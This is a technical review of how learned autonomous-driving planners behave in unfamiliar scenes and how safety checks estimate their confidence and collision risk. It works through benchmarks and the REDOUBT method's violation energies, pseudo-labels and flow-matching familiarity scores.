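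The benefit on real images was much smaller. Franc and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, using similar photographs of other objects as foreign inputs. When they combined the largest softmax probability with the distance to the nearest training vectors, the error rate on accepted familiar images was 0.652%, compared with 0.665% for the distance alone and 0.676% for the probability alone. They write that their combinations consistently beat the other methods on all measures, but their results contain exceptions, which are possible because the guarantee for ideal scores does not cover imperfect ones. When a network trained on handwritten digits had to detect pictures of clothing, a single-score method reached an AUROC of 98.5%, while the two combinations reached 96.2% and 97.6%.

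That guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The rule requires the true density ratio, which means knowing the distribution of unfamiliar scenes, and a planner's designers don't know it. Franc and colleagues set aside the problem of learning the rule, and the results of Fang and colleagues show that familiar data alone cannot solve it in general. The rule also assigns the same loss to every action in an unfamiliar scene, although creeping forward at an unknown junction is surely safer than turning across it at full speed. Finally, $r(x)$ has to be the expected loss from the decision itself. In image classification, one minus the top probability is a reasonable estimate of the chance of an error, but for a planner trained by imitation it is not the chance of a collision.

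## How planners and their confidence behave in unfamiliar scenes

An output-only check works only if the planner's confidence falls when its driving gets worse, and softmax does not guarantee this. Finding out how often it happens requires measuring both driving quality and confidence, but most benchmarks measure only driving quality.

### Driving in new cities

Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, ran five planners developed for nuPlan's American and Singaporean recordings, without retraining, in 1,182 scenes from San Francisco and four German cities. The scenes come from drone recordings, which can show road users hidden from a car's sensors. A simulator built from a car's recordings may show empty road where a pedestrian stood behind a parked bus. Because the drone recordings have no designated car for the planner to drive, Canevaro and colleagues picked a recorded vehicle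 in each 18-second window and replaced it with the planner. They discarded scenes in which a replay of the human's drive failed, and inspected the rest by eye.

They also loosened nuPlan's scoring rules, raising the distance a car may stray outside the drivable area from 0.3 metres to 3 metres and lowering the minimum time to collision from 1 second to 0.5. Under the original limits, the human drivers' own score would have dropped from about 90 to 65, mostly because of manoeuvres that were safe. The change is reasonable, but it means the benchmark can barely detect road departures.

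PDM-Closed is a rule-based planner that follows lane centrelines. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner imitate human drivers, and PLUTO also applies rules to the result. CaRL learned by reinforcement learning, driving in a simulator and receiving rewards for progress, safety and comfort. The table gives results with other road users replaying their recorded motion. Scores are out of 100, and the last column refers to an experiment, described below, with noise in the car's controls.

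| Planner | Score, familiar cities | Score, new cities | Drives without at-fault collision, new cities | Progress relative to human, new cities | Score, familiar cities with strong persistent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89% | 50% | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86% | 36% | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89% | 39% | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 79% | 49% | 52.9 |
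| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89% | 83% | 87.1 |

All five planners did much worse in the new cities, although the human drivers' recorded paths scored 91 there. PLUTO had the steepest fall, scoring 11.9 in the German city of Sindelfingen, 87% below its score in familiar cities. Diffusion Planner's score fell 76% in Munich, to 21.5. In one unprotected left turn, several planners failed to account for oncoming traffic.

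Much of the loss, however, came from cars that hardly moved. In nearly half of the scenes, PlanTF and PLUTO covered less than 20% of the human driver's distance. A car that freezes is a nuisance and sometimes a hazard, but safety checks exist to stop a different failure, in which the car drives confidently into traffic. CaRL's lead also comes mostly from making more progress. It had at-fault collisions in about 11% of scenes, the same as PDM-Closed and PLUTO. When the simulated traffic reacted to the car, CaRL collided in about 16% of scenes and PDM-Closed in 10%.

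It is hard to tell which feature of the new scenes lowered the planners' scores. German driving habits cannot fully explain the drop, because PlanTF and Diffusion Planner scored only 40 and 37 in San Francisco, where CaRL scored 86. The new scenes also have more pedestrians and cyclists and different road layouts, and the conversion from drone data may have introduced oddities. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating the effects of layout, crowding and regional habits to future work. The behaviour of the simulated traffic also affects scores. PLUTO's score rose from 37 to 63 when other vehicles could react, perhaps because they left it more room.

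### How small errors compound

In closed loop, a planner can also reach unfamiliar states through its own mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a planner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in states that the human driver visits, and each bad step costs 1. If errors had no after-effects, a drive of $T$ steps would cost about $\varepsilon T$ on average. But an error at step $t$ may put the car in a state that the training data never covered, and in the worst case the planner then errs at every remaining step. That first error costs up to $T-t+1$, so the expected cost is at most

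$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the drive's length.

On a 15-second drive with ten decisions per second and an error rate of one in a thousand, a planner would make 0.15 errors on average if no error led to others. If errors do lead to others, the average could be as high as 11.3. If the planner can always get back on course within 20 steps, each initial error accounts for at most 20 errors, and the upper limit falls to 3. The ability to recover therefore matters about as much as the error rate. A planner can learn little about recovery from recordings of careful drivers, because they seldom need to recover.

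Canevaro and colleagues tested recovery by adding random errors to the car's acceleration and steering-rate commands. One kind of noise was independent at every step. The other was persistent, like a crosswind or a misaligned wheel, and followed the rule

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \theta x_k \Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon_k ,$$

where $x_k$ is the current error in the command, $\Delta t$ the time step and $\epsilon_k$ a fresh random number from a standard bell curve. The constant $\theta$, set to 2 per second, pulls the error back towards zero, so a push in one direction lasts about half a second.

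For the same $\sigma$, the persistent noise has about half the standard deviation of the independent noise, because it settles near $\sigma/\sqrt{2\theta}$. At the strongest setting, it still lowered every planner's score more than the independent noise did, because persistent errors keep pushing the car the same way instead of partly cancelling as independent errors do. In one drive, Diffusion Planner slid from the centre of its lane into oncoming traffic over several seconds.

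PlanTF lost about half its score under strong persistent noise. CaRL lost at most 8%, going from 93.1 to 85.8 in reactive traffic. The 8% is approximate because CaRL's score had a standard deviation of almost 6 points across the three runs. Canevaro and colleagues think CaRL probably lost less because it explored during reinforcement learning. The agent tries random actions, gets into awkward positions and earns reward for getting out of them, so it practises the kind of recovery that, in Ross and Bagnell's argument, shortens the after-effects of an error.

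This is plausible but not yet established. The benchmark includes only one planner trained by reinforcement learning, CaRL, and its reward closely resembles the benchmark's score, which helps it with or without noise. The imitation planners had also trained on perturbed positions, so seeing unusual states is evidently not enough. *DriveMLP* (2026) supports the idea that closed-loop training itself helps. Its small network, with about 2.3 million parameters, trained in closed loop with only replayed traffic, yet it outperformed several imitation planners in nuPlan's reactive traffic. However, agents trained by reinforcement learning misjudged a crossing in another driving experiment, so the method doesn't guarantee good judgement.

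### Rare scenes made from ordinary ones

New cities are unfamiliar in many ways at once, while the interPlan benchmark changes one thing at a time. For *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) edited recorded nuPlan scenes to add construction zones, crashed vehicles, parked cars, jaywalkers, or a destination that requires changing lanes. They made 80 scenes, ten of each of eight types, and tested planners trained only on ordinary nuPlan data.

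On interPlan, PDM-Closed scored highest among the existing planners, with 42, compared with 92 on ordinary scenes. The best learned planners scored 25, and UrbanDriver scored 4. At accident sites, seven of the eight planners scored zero.

These scores also don't distinguish dangerous driving from excessive caution. A car that stops behind an obstacle and stays there gets zero, just like one that drives into it. Conversely, PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, but it scored about 62 in the lane-change scenes by driving safely in the wrong lane.

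Planners have improved since then, but they still score much lower in unfamiliar scenes than in ordinary ones. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner et al., 2026) combined PDM-Closed with a version of the learned planner FlowDrive and used a hand-written score to choose between their paths at every step. The combination scored 54 on interPlan and 94 on ordinary scenes. At accident sites it scored 30, while each planner alone scored zero. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang et al., 2026) compared its own planner with two other learned planners under a single protocol, with five training runs each. Diffusion Planner scored 25 on interPlan, FlowDrive 37 and ExecDiffuser 38, while all three scored between 82 and 87 on ordinary reactive scenes.

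Ranking planners by interPlan scores from different papers would be a mistake, because the same planner's score can differ widely between papers. *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 57 for its own planner, which looks like a record, but it also lists Diffusion Planner at 53, more than twice the figure that Pei and colleagues and Le Large and colleagues give. The scores may come from different sets of scenes. *G2DP* (2026) describes interPlan as having 335 scenes, and *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) reports results on an official version and on a variant named InterPlan10.

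Pei and colleagues also tested how well a planner chooses among its own candidates. They drove every candidate for eight seconds from the same copied simulator state, then compared the best score with the score of the candidate the planner had chosen. When they improved how the planner generated candidates but kept its imitation-based ranking, the best available candidate's score rose from 90.3 to 91.4, while the chosen candidate's score fell slightly, from 89.8 to 89.6. These were ordinary scenes, so a planner's ranking can be a weak guide to quality even without distribution shift.

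### What would show that a planner is overconfident

Neither *Shift & Drift* nor interPlan records how confident the planners were. A planner that froze in Munich may have assigned similar probabilities to several bad options, and one that hit a pedestrian may have assigned its path a probability of 30% or 99%, but these differences would not change their scores.

To test directly whether a planner is overconfident in unfamiliar scenes, a study would need to record the probability the planner gave its chosen path at the moment of the decision, and what happened when the car followed that path in closed loop. It would need enough of these pairs from both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. If violations became much more common in the unfamiliar scenes while the probabilities stayed about as high, the planner would be overconfident there. None of the studies covered here has all of this data for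 a driving planner.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses a similar design for robots. It compares a model's confidence before its first action with whether the trial succeeded. The trials go into $M$ groups $B_m$ by confidence, and the expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| ,$$

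where $N$ is the number of trials, $\text{acc}$ the success rate in a group and $\text{conf}$ its average confidence. If a planner were about 95% confident in each of 100 drives and 80 of them ended without a violation, the error would be 15 percentage points.

Calibration error needs careful interpretation for an imitation planner, because the planner's confidence is not an estimate of the chance of a safe drive. AUROC is more useful because it measures whether drives that end in a violation had lower confidence than clean ones. A planner that assigns 80% confidence to every decision and completes 80% of its drives safely has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 50%, so its confidence cannot help decide which drives to stop.

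In 2021, Malinin, Band and colleagues released *Shifts*, which measured prediction errors and uncertainty together. It included about 600,000 ten-second scenes from Yandex's self-driving cars in Russia, Israel and the United States. Models were trained on scenes from Moscow in dry weather, then tested on scenes from other places and scenes with rain or snow. For each scene, they output several possible paths for another vehicle and one overall uncertainty score.

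The scoring replaces the model's forecasts with perfect ones, starting with the scenes where the model is most uncertain, and tracks how fast the average error falls. Suppose the errors in four scenes are 1, 1, 2 and 8 metres, an average of 3. If the model is most uncertain about the 8-metre scene, replacing that forecast cuts the average to 1. If it is most uncertain about a 1-metre scene, the average only falls to 2.75. This tests confidence well, but only for forecasts, so the dataset cannot show whether a confident plan ends in a crash.

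### Confident maps that lead off the road

*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines confidence in systems that plan directly from sensor data. Such systems may build a bird's-eye map of the surroundings along the way. In the paper's examples, the map marked a non-drivable area as drivable with high confidence, and the planned path went into it. The paper also reports high calibration errors across existing systems of this kind. However, the confidence in the examples is the map's confidence, not the planner's confidence in its choice among candidates, which an output-only check uses.

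Their remedy changes how the system uses the map. For each pixel the network outputs a range of scores instead of a single one, and sampling from that range gives an average probability $p$ that the pixel is drivable. If $H$ is the entropy of the drivable-or-not question in bits, the pixel's safety score is

$$S = p\,(1-H) + 0.5\,H .$$

The score moves towards 0.5 as uncertainty increases, so a pixel with $p = 0.99$ scores 0.95 and one with $p = 0.9$ scores only 0.71. Each candidate path gets the score of its worst pixel, and the planner drops any path that crosses a non-drivable pixel.

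Ryu and colleagues tested this on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from nuPlan recordings in which other road users do not react. DiffusionDrive, the planner they built on, stayed within the drivable area in 96% of all test scenes but in only 79% of a subset of difficult and safety-critical ones. SUPER-AD did so in 97% and 84%, respectively.

About 7 of the 9.5 points of improvement on the difficult subset came from checking the planned path against the map, without using the map's uncertainty. The planner with a new camera encoder and no map check had an overall score of 59.7. The map check raised this to 66.6, and adding the map's uncertainty raised it to 69.2. Le Large and colleagues found a similar benefit for collisions. In 1,118 ordinary scenes, their combined planner had 40 at-fault collisions without a safety check and 16 with a simple one that assumed other road users would keep their current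 velocity. Neither check relies on the planner's confidence in its chosen path.

The difficult NAVSIM scenes include unprotected turns and dense traffic, but they come from the same collection of recordings as the other scenes, so they aren't necessarily unfamiliar. SUPER-AD also models only aleatoric uncertainty, such as uncertainty caused by noise or occlusion. Ryu and colleagues leave uncertainty from the model itself to future work.

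### Driving questions in glare and fog

The clearest measurements of confidence under worsening conditions come from models that answer questions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that take in images and text, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, which can also plan trajectories. The models answered 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, 1,117 about objects in street scenes, 1,000 about distances and other spatial quantities, and 50 spatial puzzles. They then repeated the tests with artificial glare, fog, motion blur or a partly obscured lens.

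Glare worsened results the most on the street-scene questions. Each table cell gives the result with clean images, then the result with glare, in percent or percentage points. The average confidence is an estimate, calculated by adding the calibration error to the accuracy. This assumes that the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, which is reasonable because the calibration errors here are so large.

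| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Estimated average confidence | AUROC for telling right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 92 → 93 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 93 → 93 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 74 → 78 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 69 → 67 | 51.7 → 55.2 |
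| DriveFusionQA | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 59 → 58 | 61.6 → 54.9 |

Three models lost between 7 and 13 points of accuracy, but their confidence did not fall at all. Alpamayo's confidence fell by about 2 points while its accuracy fell by 5. This is direct evidence that models can be overconfident under distribution shift when they answer questions about driving. It does not settle whether planners are overconfident in unfamiliar scenes, because planners produce trajectories rather than answers, and glare degrades the image of a familiar junction without making the junction itself unfamiliar.

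The AUROC figures are based on a more elaborate score than the models' raw confidence, one that combines entropy with how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to the answer. Even so, in glare this score separated LLaVA-OneVision's right and wrong answers barely better than guessing.

The results varied considerably by task. On the theory-test questions, the four kinds of image damage changed accuracy by only about two points, perhaps because general knowledge of driving is often enough to answer them. But the AUROC was between 49% and 57% even with clean images. On the questions about distances and other spatial quantities, Gemma 4 was badly overconfident even with clean images, with 13% accuracy and a calibration error of 62 points.

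Making a model more accurate did not reliably make its confidence more trustworthy. Mammen and colleagues tried a method that emphasises the parts of an image the model attends to most. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the clean theory-test questions by 7.4 points but worsened both its calibration error and its AUROC.

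## Estimating the risk of a decision without examples of violations

A planner's confidence does not measure crash risk, so a safety check has to estimate that risk another way. Recordings of human driving contain almost no violations, which makes it hard to train a network to tell drives that end in a violation from drives that do not. *REDOUBT*, the method of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, replaces the missing examples with a rule that measures how close each planned path comes to obstacles and road edges. A network learns to predict which paths come too close, and a separate network estimates how familiar the scene is. The method then combines both results with the planner's own confidence.

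### Why the recordings contain so few violations

Human drivers seldom crash, and people who collect driving data for planners try to avoid recording bad driving. According to Karnchanachari and colleagues, most other datasets mix manual and automated driving. They used only manual driving in nuPlan so that planners would not imitate an automated system's flaws. They also left out heavy rain and night driving, which would have made their automatic labelling of road users less reliable. Although these choices help planners learn to drive, they make nuPlan less useful for learning what a violation looks like.

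Simulation can supply some of the missing examples. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) reports 68 collisions by Diffusion Planner in a standard set of nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, about 7% of the set. At that rate, simulating one drive in each of the 300,000 scenes Wang and colleagues trained on would yield about 21,000 collisions. Even a fifth of that rate would yield thousands. The main obstacle to getting labels is therefore the computation required, rather than any limit in principle.

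But simulated labels record one planner's mistakes, so engineers would have to collect them again after each retraining. Their accuracy also depends on how realistically the simulated traffic behaves. Some planners rely on simulation anyway. The "scoring-based" planners that *FlowR2A* describes learn to predict the rewards a simulator gives to different paths.

A yes-or-no label also leaves out the margin of safety, so a path that misses a cyclist by 5 centimetres gets the same label as one that misses by 5 metres. Geometry can be used to distinguish them. The robot planner *iPlanner* (2023), for example, scores paths by their distance from obstacles in a reconstruction of the robot's surroundings, and its network also predicts a collision probability for each path.

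### From a planned path to a violation energy

The calculation in *REDOUBT* starts by dividing the map into a grid and marking every cell that the car must not enter. It then measures each cell's distance to the nearest edge of a forbidden area, counting distances as positive outside such areas and negative inside. These values form a signed distance field. *FeaXDrive* (2026), which uses one to keep planned paths on the road, explains that the distance gives more information than a simple inside-or-outside test because it also shows how much margin remains or how far the path has gone over the edge.

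A car is not a point, so Wang and colleagues cover it with circles of radius $R$. For every time step of the path, they look up the distance $d$ at the centre of each circle. If $d$ is less than $R$, the circle overlaps a forbidden area and adds a penalty:

$$\varphi_{\text{collision}}(d) = \max(0,\; e^{R-d}-1), \qquad \varphi_{\text{edge}}(d) = \max(0,\; R-d).$$

With $R = 1$ metre, the penalties are as follows.

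| Distance $d$ | Collision penalty | Road-edge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 m | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 m | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0 m | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 m | 3.48 | 1.50 |

Wang and colleagues chose an exponential penalty for obstacles to make the score very sensitive near them, and a linear one for leaving the road to avoid penalizing small departures too heavily. However, the two penalties are almost equal for small overlaps and differ much only when the circle is deep inside the forbidden area.

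The risk at a given distance from an obstacle depends on the vehicle's width. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), the paper that introduced Diffusion Planner, lists the nuPlan car as 2.30 metres wide and a small delivery vehicle as 1.03 metres wide. If an obstacle is 0.6 metres to the side of the vehicle's centre line, the delivery vehicle clears it by 8.5 centimetres, but the nuPlan car hits it.

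A circle with a radius of 1 metre would not even reach the sides of the nuPlan car. That car is 5.18 metres long, and covering it with three circles in a row takes a radius of at least

$$\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{5.18}{6}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2.30}{2}\right)^2} \approx 1.44 \text{ metres}.$$

At their widest points, these circles stick out 29 centimetres beyond the car's sides. A parked van 20 centimetres away would add a small penalty, while a pedestrian half a metre away would add none.

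The violation energy is the sum of the penalties over all $N$ circles, averaged over the $T$ time steps:

$$E = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i^t\,\varphi(d_i^t).$$

The mask $M_i^t$ is 1 if circle $i$ touches a forbidden area of the relevant kind at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. Each path gets one energy for collisions and one for road edges.

### How the threshold sets the label

Wang and colleagues give each energy a pseudo-label of 1, for a violation, if $E > \varepsilon$, and 0 otherwise. They do not report a value for the threshold $\varepsilon$, but the choice matters a great deal because averaging gives brief events low energies. An eight-second path with ten steps per second has 80 steps. If one circle comes to $d = 0.6$ metres in a single step and nothing else adds to the collision energy, that energy is $0.49/80$, or about 0.006.

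The next table compares three paths under three possible thresholds, again with $R = 1$ metre and only one circle affected. For the narrow delivery vehicle, the first two paths are near misses and the third is a crash.

| Path | Collision energy | $\varepsilon = 0.001$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0.6$ m for one step | 0.006 | Violation | Safe | Safe |
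| $d = 0.6$ m for ten steps | 0.061 | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| $d = -0.5$ m for one step | 0.044 | Violation | Violation | Safe |

A threshold of 0.05 classifies the crash as safe and the one-second near miss as a violation. The lowest threshold correctly flags the crash but also flags the briefest near miss. Using the largest penalty along the path instead of the average would prevent 79 harmless steps from masking a short, deep overlap.

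The threshold also discards much of the detail the energy was supposed to add. Wang and colleagues present the energy as a dense, continuous measure of risk, in contrast to sparse yes-or-no labels, but they train the network on a yes-or-no version of it. These labels don't distinguish a path just over the threshold from one far beyond it. The main gain is being able to label every path in the training data without waiting for a crash.

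### Training the prediction head

A prediction head, a small network added to an existing planner, learns from these labels. Wang and colleagues first train the planner in the usual way. Then they freeze the weights of its encoder and decoder and train the head for 25 passes through the data. Freezing the weights ensures that the planner drives exactly as before, but it also means that the head cannot recover anything the encoder has dropped, such as a missing green arrow.

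For each of the two kinds of violation, the head outputs a raw score $f$, which the sigmoid function converts into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{E} = \sigma(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

The training loss for a pseudo-label $y$ is the binary cross-entropy,

$$-\,y\log\hat{E} - (1-y)\log(1-\hat{E}).$$

If the label is 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. A third output predicts the imitation error, which is the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. There is no human path to compare with on the road, so this prediction is the car's only indication of how far its plan departs from what a human would have done.

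Wang and colleagues call $\hat{E}$ the estimated probability of a violation, but strictly it is the probability that the energy exceeds the threshold. If 10% of the planned paths in familiar scenes exceed the threshold but only 1% of drives end in a crash, a perfectly trained head will output 10% on average. That output can still help rank decisions by risk, but an engineer who reads 10% as the chance of a crash will overestimate it by a factor of ten.

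### Traffic that moves

The distance field works best for parked cars and kerbs. In the left turn across oncoming traffic, the danger is a car that has not yet arrived. Suppose an oncoming car is 45 metres from the point where the paths cross and travels at 15 metres per second. Both it and the turning car will reach that point in three seconds. If the field contains only the current positions of other road users, the nearest obstacle is 45 metres from the crossing point, so the plan gets an energy of zero.

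A field of present positions would also often make the opposite mistake, counting a collision where none would happen. If two cars are both travelling at 10 metres per second, one 20 metres behind the other, the rear car will reach the front car's present position in two seconds. The field would count this as a collision, even though the front car will have moved on 20 metres by then.

It is unclear how *REDOUBT* handles this. Its introduction describes energy scores based on future distances to obstacles or surrounding road users, but its formal description builds the field from a mask of obstacles and off-road areas and doesn't explain how other vehicles move within it. The symbols $d_i^t$ and $M_i^t$ depend on time, but they would even in a static field, because the planned car moves.

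Other methods are more explicit about time. Diffusion Planner can use an energy function to steer a path away from collisions while generating it. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* computes this energy from the distance between the car and each neighbouring vehicle at every time step, using the planner's predictions of where those vehicles will be. It uses the distance field only for road edges. *BridgeGuard* (2026), which adds a learned safety field to a frozen planner, also compares the car and each obstacle at the same future moment.

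Engineers who make labels from recordings don't need predictions, because the recording shows where everyone went. But the other drivers were reacting to the human driving the recorded car, and they might react differently to the planner's path. The label also treats the plan as a fixed eight-second path, while in closed loop the planner keeps revising it, so the car may never reach a collision that the plan would cause in its seventh second.

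The head is worth training mainly if its labels include the recorded future motion of other road users. It can then learn which plans tend to run into traffic that has not yet arrived, which the car cannot calculate at the moment of the decision. If the labels cover only stationary things, the head merely approximates an energy that the car could calculate directly from the map, the visible obstacles and the planned path, all of which are available while it drives.

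*Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set* tests a plan directly against moving traffic without training on labels of risk. It uses predictions of other road users' motion to draw the region each could plausibly reach, then checks whether the plan enters any of these regions. A statistical method called conformal prediction adjusts the regions so that they contain the true paths with a chosen high probability. This guarantee may fail in unfamiliar scenes, so a further step makes the regions more or less cautious depending on how accurate the predictor has been. That step helps only if the predictor has already made visible mistakes. At a busy junction, regions large enough to be safe might also leave no gap to drive through.

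### Closeness is not the same as harm

Even with perfect knowledge of everyone's motion, the energy would measure only closeness. It has no term for speed, object type or fault, although nuPlan's scoring counts an *at-fault* collision as the violation.

In one plan, the nuPlan car, with its three circles of 1.44 metres, drives past a row of parked vans at walking pace for eight seconds with a gap of 20 centimetres. Each circle adds a penalty of about 0.09 at every step, so the collision energy is 0.28. In another plan, the car drives at 15 metres per second over a pedestrian standing in the middle of its path. The pedestrian is under the circles for only about five time steps, so the energy is about 0.10, and no threshold can label this plan a violation and the first one safe.

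Other methods share this weakness with *REDOUBT*. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) reviews methods that estimate risk from measurable stand-ins for collisions. It concludes that their results depend mainly on the assumptions behind the stand-in, because nobody has calibrated them against actual collisions. The most common stand-in is time to collision, which is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present velocity. It accounts for speed, so a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second give a time to collision of two seconds. But it assumes that nobody brakes or turns, which is a poor assumption at a junction.

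A head trained on many imperfect pseudo-labels can still learn which plans are riskier, because most paths that end in a collision come close to something first. In closed-loop simulation, the head's scores ranked drives that ended in a violation above clean ones more often than not. A direct test of the labels would simulate every planned path in the training set, record the real violations, and compare a head trained on those with one trained on the pseudo-labels. This would be practical at a collision rate of a few per cent, and it would show how much worse the head performs when trained on pseudo-labels.

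### Can the risk estimate be overconfident too?

Like the planner, the head learned only from familiar types of scene, which did not include unprotected turns. A sigmoid is a softmax over two options with one score fixed at zero, so its output can also be close to 0 or 1 where there is no data. If the head gives the turn a raw score of −5, the estimated risk is 0.7%, even though there were no training examples of such turns to check it against.

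*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a similar problem in robotics. Robots used a learned model of their surroundings to estimate which states were safe. When the method did not account for the model's uncertainty, it overconfidently classed unsafe states as safe. The remedy was to also treat states as failures when an ensemble of models disagreed too much about them.

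The problem also affects safety filters that enforce constraints learned from past data. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists as an open question how such a filter can guarantee that a safe action will remain available in an unfamiliar state, since the data contain no safe precedent for that state.

The head may do better than the planner's own ranking in new places if it learns geometry. A path over a kerb is a violation in every city, whereas going on green is right only where a signal holds back the oncoming cars. But the head might instead rely on easier clues from familiar types of scene. For instance, it might learn that left turns are usually harmless because those in the recordings were protected. *REDOUBT* therefore also needs an input check.

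### How latent flow matching scores a scene

The input check estimates how probable the encoder's vector is among the vectors of familiar scenes. It uses flow matching, a method that learns to move random points until they are distributed like the data. People normally use flow matching to generate new examples, as *Introduction to Flow Matching with Robotics* does to produce robot arm positions that avoid obstacles. *REDOUBT* runs the movement backwards to estimate how probable a given vector is. The method is called "latent" because it works on encoder vectors rather than the raw scene.

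Training begins by drawing a random starting point $z_0$ from a simple distribution and an encoder vector $z_1$ from the familiar scenes. A straight line connects them, and at time $t$ between 0 and 1 the point on the line is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1.$$

The velocity along the line is $z_1 - z_0$. A network $u_\theta$ sees only the point $z_t$ and the time $t$, and has to predict the velocity. Its loss is the average of

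$$\lVert u_\theta(z_t, t) - (z_1 - z_0)\rVert^2.$$

In one dimension, with $z_0 = -1$, $z_1 = 3$ and $t = 0.25$, the point is at 0 and the correct velocity is 4. Many other lines pass through 0 at that time with different velocities, so the network learns their average. Following these average velocities from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ turns the starting distribution into the data distribution. Wang and colleagues convert $t$ into sine and cosine waves of several frequencies to make it easier for the network to use.

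To score a new scene, the program starts at its vector $z_1$ and follows the velocities backwards in small steps until it reaches a starting point $z_0$. The log-likelihood of the scene is then

$$\log p_1(z_1) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot u_\theta(z_t,t)\,dt.$$

The first term measures how probable the starting point was. The integral accounts for the flow spreading points apart, which lowers the density because the same probability covers more space. The divergence, $\nabla\cdot u_\theta$, measures how fast the points spread.

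For example, suppose a flow doubles every distance, and its starting distribution is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A scene at $z_1 = 2$ then comes from $z_0 = 1$, where the log density is −1.42. Subtracting the integral, which is $\log 2$ or 0.69, gives the scene a log-likelihood of −2.11, the same as under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A scene at $z_1 = 8$ comes from $z_0 = 4$ and has a log-likelihood of −9.61, which an input check could flag as unfamiliar.

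Wang and colleagues start the flow from a mixture of several bell curves instead of a single one. Driving scenes plausibly form clusters, such as waiting at a light, following another car or turning. A smooth flow cannot split a single bell curve into fully separate clusters, so it leaves thin bridges of probability between them. An odd scene that falls on a bridge might then pass as familiar.

Suppose two clusters lie at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A mixture of two bell curves is about one forty-fifth as dense in the empty middle as at the centre of a cluster. A single bell curve with the same overall spread is densest in the middle. The flow can correct much of this in training, but it has less to correct with the mixture.

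The score is still a density in a space the encoder defines, so it has the general weaknesses of density models. Its advantage here is that it doesn't depend on which path the planner selects, though *REDOUBT* gives up part of that advantage in the next step.

### Adding the planner's confidence

*REDOUBT* summarizes the planner's confidence in a single number and combines it with both the scene's likelihood and the estimated risk:

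$$E_p = \log\sum_{i} e^{p_i},$$

$$E_{\text{familiar}} = \lambda \log p_1(z_1) + (1-\lambda)E_p, \qquad E_{\text{risk}} = \lambda \hat{E} + (1-\lambda)E_p.$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues first normalize the terms to comparable scales. Collisions and road edges have separate risk scores. A high $E_p$ is supposed to mean that the planner is confident.

The formula for $E_p$ comes from the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, but with one important difference. Liu and colleagues apply it to a network's raw scores, while Wang and colleagues define $p_i$ as the probability of a candidate. If the $p_i$ are true probabilities, $E_p$ can hardly vary. With six candidates, it is lowest when all have a probability of one sixth, and highest when one has 100%:

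$$\log\left(6e^{1/6}\right) \approx 1.96, \qquad \log(e + 5) \approx 2.04.$$

Normalizing could stretch this narrow range but could not add information. For small values, $e^{p} \approx 1 + p + p^2/2$. Since the probabilities always sum to 1, $E_p$ depends mostly on the sum of their squares. That sum measures how strongly one candidate dominates, so it would add little to what entropy already provides.

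An energy score computed from a network's raw scores can separate familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly than softmax confidence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a familiar picture a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. When the threshold was set so that 95% of familiar images passed, an average of 33% of unfamiliar images from six collections also passed with the energy score, compared with 51% with the softmax probability. The average AUROC improved much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, so the benefit depends on where the threshold lies.

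Wang and colleagues write that they use the energy "instead of directly using softmax probabilities", which suggests that their program uses raw scores even though the formula shows probabilities. That would make $E_p$ more useful.

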